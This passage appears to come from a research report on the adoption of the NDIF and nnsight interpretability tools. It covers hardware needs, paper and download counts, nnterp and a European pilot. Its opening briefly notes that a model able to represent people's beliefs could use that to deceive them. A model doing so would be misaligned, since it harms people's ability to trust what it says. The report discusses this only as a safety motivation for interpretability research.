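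Prakash and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence of the mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, although the relevant information was in different parts of the hidden state there. None of the three models could reliably answer questions about who had seen what when there were three characters instead of two.

The work relates to AI safety because a model that can represent what people believe could use that ability to deceive them. Prakash and colleagues argue that deception is hard to detect from a model's output alone, which makes it useful to know what this kind of reasoning looks like inside the model. They did not test any model for deception.

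### Whether NDIF made the difference

The memory figures below assume two bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit.

| Topic | Model | Where it ran | Could the group have run it without NDIF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | Yes, it needs about 140 GB and the group had 192 GB |
| Layers | Llama 3.1 405B | Almost certainly NDIF | Not at 16-bit precision, but perhaps at 8-bit |
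| Layers | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 3 | Own GPUs | Yes |
| Beliefs | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Own GPUs, with nnsight | Yes |
| Beliefs | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Own GPUs or NDIF | Yes |
| Beliefs | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | NDIF | Not on the GPUs used for the other models |

The Stanford group did not need NDIF for its main results. NDIF did not host the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, so the group ran it on four of its own A6000 GPUs in about a day. The base model is the same size, so it would have fit on those GPUs too. Using NDIF kept the GPUs free, but it probably didn't save much time on the experiments. Skipping each of the model's 80 layers on ten prompts takes 800 runs. At the speeds that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured, sending each run to NDIF separately would add about five minutes in total, while not having to load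 the model would save only 43 seconds.

NDIF mattered more for the 405B model. Csordás and colleagues don't say where they ran it, but it isn't among the models they list as run locally. Its 16-bit weights take up 810 gigabytes, over four times what the A6000s could hold. The group also used four H200 GPUs for another experiment, with about 564 gigabytes of memory in total, so an 8-bit version might have fitted on those.

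Prakash and colleagues state that they ran an 8-bit version of the 405B model on NDIF. That version needs about 405 gigabytes of memory, and their two A100 GPUs had 160 in total. This is the clearest case of a group using NDIF for a model that its stated hardware could not handle. They give conflicting accounts of where they ran Qwen, one naming their own GPUs and the other NDIF.

In both papers, the detailed findings come from models with 70 billion parameters. The appendices include 405B results, which are useful for checking that the pattern holds at a larger scale, but neither paper's central claim depends on them.

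The two groups also had different ties to the tools. Three of the eight people who wrote the beliefs paper, Prakash, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau, also worked on the nnsight paper, and the NSF grant for NDIF helped fund the research. Their use of NDIF shows that it could support a demanding study, but gives little evidence of whether other researchers were adopting it.

The Stanford paper is better evidence of outside adoption, since none of its three authors worked on the nnsight paper. However, they thank NDIF's engineers for support with the experiments and Bau for feedback, so their experience may have been smoother than that of users without that help.

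Outsiders had already tried the tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Clément Dumas and Gonçalo Paulo for their feedback as early research adopters, along with many unnamed testers of a pilot service for Llama 3.1 405B. The acknowledgments don't identify which published results came from this early use.

Researchers without suitable hardware should benefit most from NDIF, but both groups had GPUs that could run a 70-billion-parameter model. A researcher without such GPUs could have used NDIF to repeat the Stanford group's experiments on the Llama base models, but not the comparisons with Qwen 3 or the Instruct model, which NDIF didn't host at the time. Prakash and colleagues say that anyone without enough computing power can reproduce their results for the 70B and Qwen models through NDIF.

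## How widely the tools are used, and how far the counts can be trusted

NDIF does not appear to publish how many people use it or how many experiments its servers run. Its home page has counters for papers, code repositories, GitHub stars and GPUs, but none for users. That leaves indirect measures:

| Measure | Latest value | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers "using NDIF" | 32 | April 2026 | Papers that NDIF lists under that heading |
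| Papers for NDIF and nnsight together | 110+ | June 2026 | Probably papers that cite or use either tool |
| GitHub stars for nnsight | 951 | Between May and August 2026 | Accounts that bookmarked the code |
| GitHub forks of nnsight | 91 | Between May and August 2026 | Copies of the code made on GitHub |
| Downloads of nnsight | 6,807 a week | April 2026 | Downloads, including repeated and automatic ones |
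| Discord members | 1,200+ | June 2026 | Accounts that joined the chat server |

The two June figures come from an unofficial copy of NDIF's home page, so they are less certain than the others. The Discord number is also hard to interpret, because someone who joined in 2024 to ask one question still counts as a member.

### Why NDIF has two paper counts

In late April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF". In the June copy of its home page, NDIF credits "NDIF and NNsight" with "110+ published papers". It is very unlikely that 78 new papers appeared in six weeks. The page also lists "850+" stars for nnsight, but the library already had 891 on 10 April, so NDIF probably wrote that text in the spring. Both paper counts may have been on its site at the same time.

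Stricter standards for the shorter list don't obviously explain the gap either, since NDIF describes both sets as papers at top venues such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

The most likely explanation is that the larger number includes more kinds of paper. NDIF's GitHub page describes its ndif-citations program as an "automated pipeline to discover and catalog papers citing or using NDIF/NNsight". Such a catalogue would include papers whose researchers ran nnsight on their own hardware, and papers that mention it only under related work. For example, it would include *nnterp* and *eDIF*, which both cite the nnsight paper and build on the library, but a list of research that used NDIF would leave them out because neither reports an experiment on NDIF's machines.

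NDIF doesn't say that the 110+ figure came from this program, so the connection is an inference. The timing fits, because the program's code was last updated on 7 April 2026.

The better estimate of how many papers ran experiments on NDIF is 32, but this count may include some papers that didn't and miss others that did. Because nnsight and NDIF share one citation, the citation alone can't show which papers used NDIF, and NDIF doesn't explain how these papers were identified. It asks researchers to email it when they publish, which suggests that it expects to miss some papers.

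A plain citation total would be less informative than either number because it would mix all the kinds of paper above. Databases may also split the total, since nnsight's package page provides a citation for the 2024 preprint and NDIF's site provides one for the 2025 conference paper.

### Stars, forks and downloads

A GitHub star takes one click, and people rarely remove it when they stop using a project. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, has starred nnsight, according to SourcePulse's *Neel Nanda*, a profile on a site that tracks open-source software. Nanda therefore knows of the library but may not use it. Forking a project takes slightly more intent, but many forks never receive any new code. LFX Insights' *MinIO*, a page on the Linux Foundation's dashboard, cautions that people can artificially inflate both numbers, though nothing suggests that anyone has done so for nnsight.

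| Date | nnsight stars |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 155 |
| August 2025 | 626 |
| February 2026 | 820 |
| 10 April 2026 | 891 |
| Between 26 May and 22 August 2026 | 951 |

The last row comes from Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, a listing that was online on 22 August. The newest code change it shows for any NDIF project is from 26 May, so the star count may have been almost three months old by then. nnsight gained about 12 stars a week between late February and 10 April. After that, it gained about nine a week if the count of 951 dates from late May, or about three a week if it dates from August.

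Comparing nnsight with its rivals is harder because sites update their counts at different times. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* listed 2,593 stars for TransformerLens in April 2026, but skills.sh's *transformer lens interpretability*, an undated guide for AI coding assistants, lists "2,900+". The guide seems to belong to the same collection as an nnsight guide that lists "730+" stars, a level nnsight passed between August 2025 and February 2026. If both guides date from about the same time, SourcePulse's April figure was already out of date.

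The collection's star counts are therefore the closest thing to a same-day comparison of the tools. The download figures come from DepScope, a service that monitors software packages.

| Library | Stars, probably late 2025 or early 2026 | Weekly downloads, April to early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 2,900+ | 19,775 |
| nnsight | 730+ | 6,807 |
| pyvene | 840+ | 1,004 |

TransformerLens has about four times as many stars as nnsight and three times as many downloads. Pyvene had more stars than nnsight, according to skills.sh's *pyvene-interventions*, but nnsight had nearly seven times as many downloads as pyvene. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to use. Stars are more likely to be the poor guide, because a download at least means that a person or a program fetched the software.

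Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use nnsight. PyPI, the index Python users install packages from, logs every download separately, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. A student who opens a Colab notebook on five different days may install nnsight five times, and automated tests can install it whenever someone changes a line of code. Installing nnterp also downloads nnsight. But a lab that installs the library once on a shared cluster may add a single download for a dozen users.

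Servers that copy PyPI, called mirrors, also push up download counts on release days, according to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*. This could affect nnsight's counts, since it had 118 versions by the end of April 2026. It probably didn't affect the weekly figure above, since DepScope dates the latest release at that point to 20 March.

Downloads are more useful for tracking one library over time, because some of these distortions stay roughly constant. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,970 downloads of nnsight in a month in mid-2024. At the April 2026 rate, the monthly figure would be about 29,000. Use has very likely grown a lot, though some of the tenfold rise may come from automated installations.

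### Evidence on independent alignment researchers

No survey appears to cover the tools used by alignment researchers outside universities and companies. Only a handful of examples exist, and the most informative is nnterp.

Clément Dumas wrote nnterp independently of Northeastern, while affiliated with MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and with the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay. nnsight runs Hugging Face's own code for each model, so its results match the original model exactly, but the layer names differ between models. The layers are `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. nnterp provides shared names, so a researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for both.

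Different names produce an error message, but changes in what a layer returns may not. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library made Llama and Qwen layers return their activations directly instead of in a tuple. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

nnterp guards against this by testing each model when it loads. It checks that:

- the outputs of each component have the expected shape
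- attention probabilities add up to 1, if the user has asked for them
- interventions change the model's output
- skipping a layer doesn't let later words affect earlier ones.

According to Dumas, these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees, and warns that access to attention probabilities is especially fragile because it depends on variable names in Hugging Face's code.

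NDIF has since added nnterp to its own tools. It hosts the code on its GitHub account, where nnterp had 108 stars and 10 forks in April 2026. *NDIF*, a poster abstract from Northeastern, lists nnterp as one of three core tools, with nnsight and Workbench. A researcher from the alignment community has thus shaped how others use nnsight, though it is unknown how many of those users work independently.

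The remaining examples are weaker. A copy of a GitHub topic page from February 2025 lists a public nnsight reimplementation of AtP*, a Google DeepMind method that approximates activation patching with less computation. The sparse-autoencoder library SAELens also works with nnsight, but SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* describes its integration with TransformerLens as deeper. Independent researchers can also come across nnsight in ARENA's exercises.

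Many independent researchers may not need nnsight. Someone studying a small, well-known transformer can use TransformerLens, and the skills.sh guide to that library suggests nnsight or pyvene mainly for other architectures. nnsight's advantage is greatest for large or unusual models, but independent researchers also need somewhere to run the large ones.

### What limits use

According to its FAQ, NDIF reserves its NSF-funded computers for "educational and research users with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator". This follows from the purpose of the grant, which NSF announced as a way to give U.S. researchers access to large models. NDIF tells everyone else that nnsight is available worldwide and runs on their own hardware. That works well for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it isn't much help to a researcher who wants to study Llama 3.1 405B and has no U.S. affiliation or collaborator.

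It's unclear how strictly NDIF applies the rule. The FAQ says the computers "will be" available on these terms, after users create an account through CILogin, a login service for researchers. The home page simply offers a free account.

The choice of models is also limited, so the Stanford group ran some experiments on its own GPUs. NDIF responds that it can load other models on demand, but users still depend on NDIF having the capacity to do so.

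Users also have to keep up with new versions. nnsight went from 0.6.3 in March 2026 to 0.8.4 in November, and its examples now load models with a different class from the one Dumas built nnterp on. Some breakages, like the one in transformers 4.54, start at Hugging Face, outside NDIF's control. The developers have responded by adopting nnterp and providing documentation for AI coding assistants. NDIF offers plugins that give Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex current information about the library, which should help with old notebooks if someone checks the results.

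No update to nnsight or NDIF will give outside researchers access to the internals of closed models. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, argued that the secrecy of these models severely limits scientific progress, and presented NDIF and nnsight as a response. But outside researchers who want to know how Claude or ChatGPT works inside can only study an open model and hope that it works similarly.

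### eDIF, a European counterpart

NDIF publishes its server software, so people outside the US can build their own service. A group led from Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany built one with the NDIF team and tested it between 12 May and 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme.

The group recruited by email and on Discord and received 29 applications. Applicants needed a European affiliation, a focus on interpretability and an experiment that would fit on the hardware. The group chose 16 researchers from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. Participants started with tutorial notebooks, including one on gender bias, then ran their own experiments and gave feedback halfway through. They used activation patching and the logit lens most.

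The main server had eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Its three main models took up all of them:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 |

Two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about half a gigabyte for its weights, occupied a whole 48-gigabyte card. For a small service, this restriction limits the choice of models as much as the total amount of hardware does.

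Use rose from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server handled most requests but occasionally froze or had errors. Models split across several GPUs sometimes crashed, and participants waited a long time to download activations. On average, they rated getting started and ease of use 4.2 out of 5, and intuitiveness 4.0. Many preferred nnsight to alternatives such as TransformerLens, mainly because it could run experiments remotely.

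The organisers picked the people who gave these ratings partly for their motivation and their need for computing power, so researchers in general would probably give lower ratings. One participant running an experiment like the Stanford group's layer-skipping test could have sent more than 700 requests in an afternoon, so the peak in requests does not measure the number of users.

The pilot gives better evidence that others can run NDIF's software. By following NDIF's official installation guide, the group got a service working with a 70-billion-parameter model. Moving it to a supercomputing cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University was harder. The cluster's AMD GPUs needed only small changes to the code, but the cluster didn't allow Docker, the packaging system NDIF's server relies on, so the group had to rebuild part of the setup. The cluster also allocated computing time in fixed slots,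 which suit a long calculation better than a service that must be ready whenever a user sends an experiment. A university that wants its own version of NDIF will therefore probably need dedicated machines, even if it already has a supercomputer.
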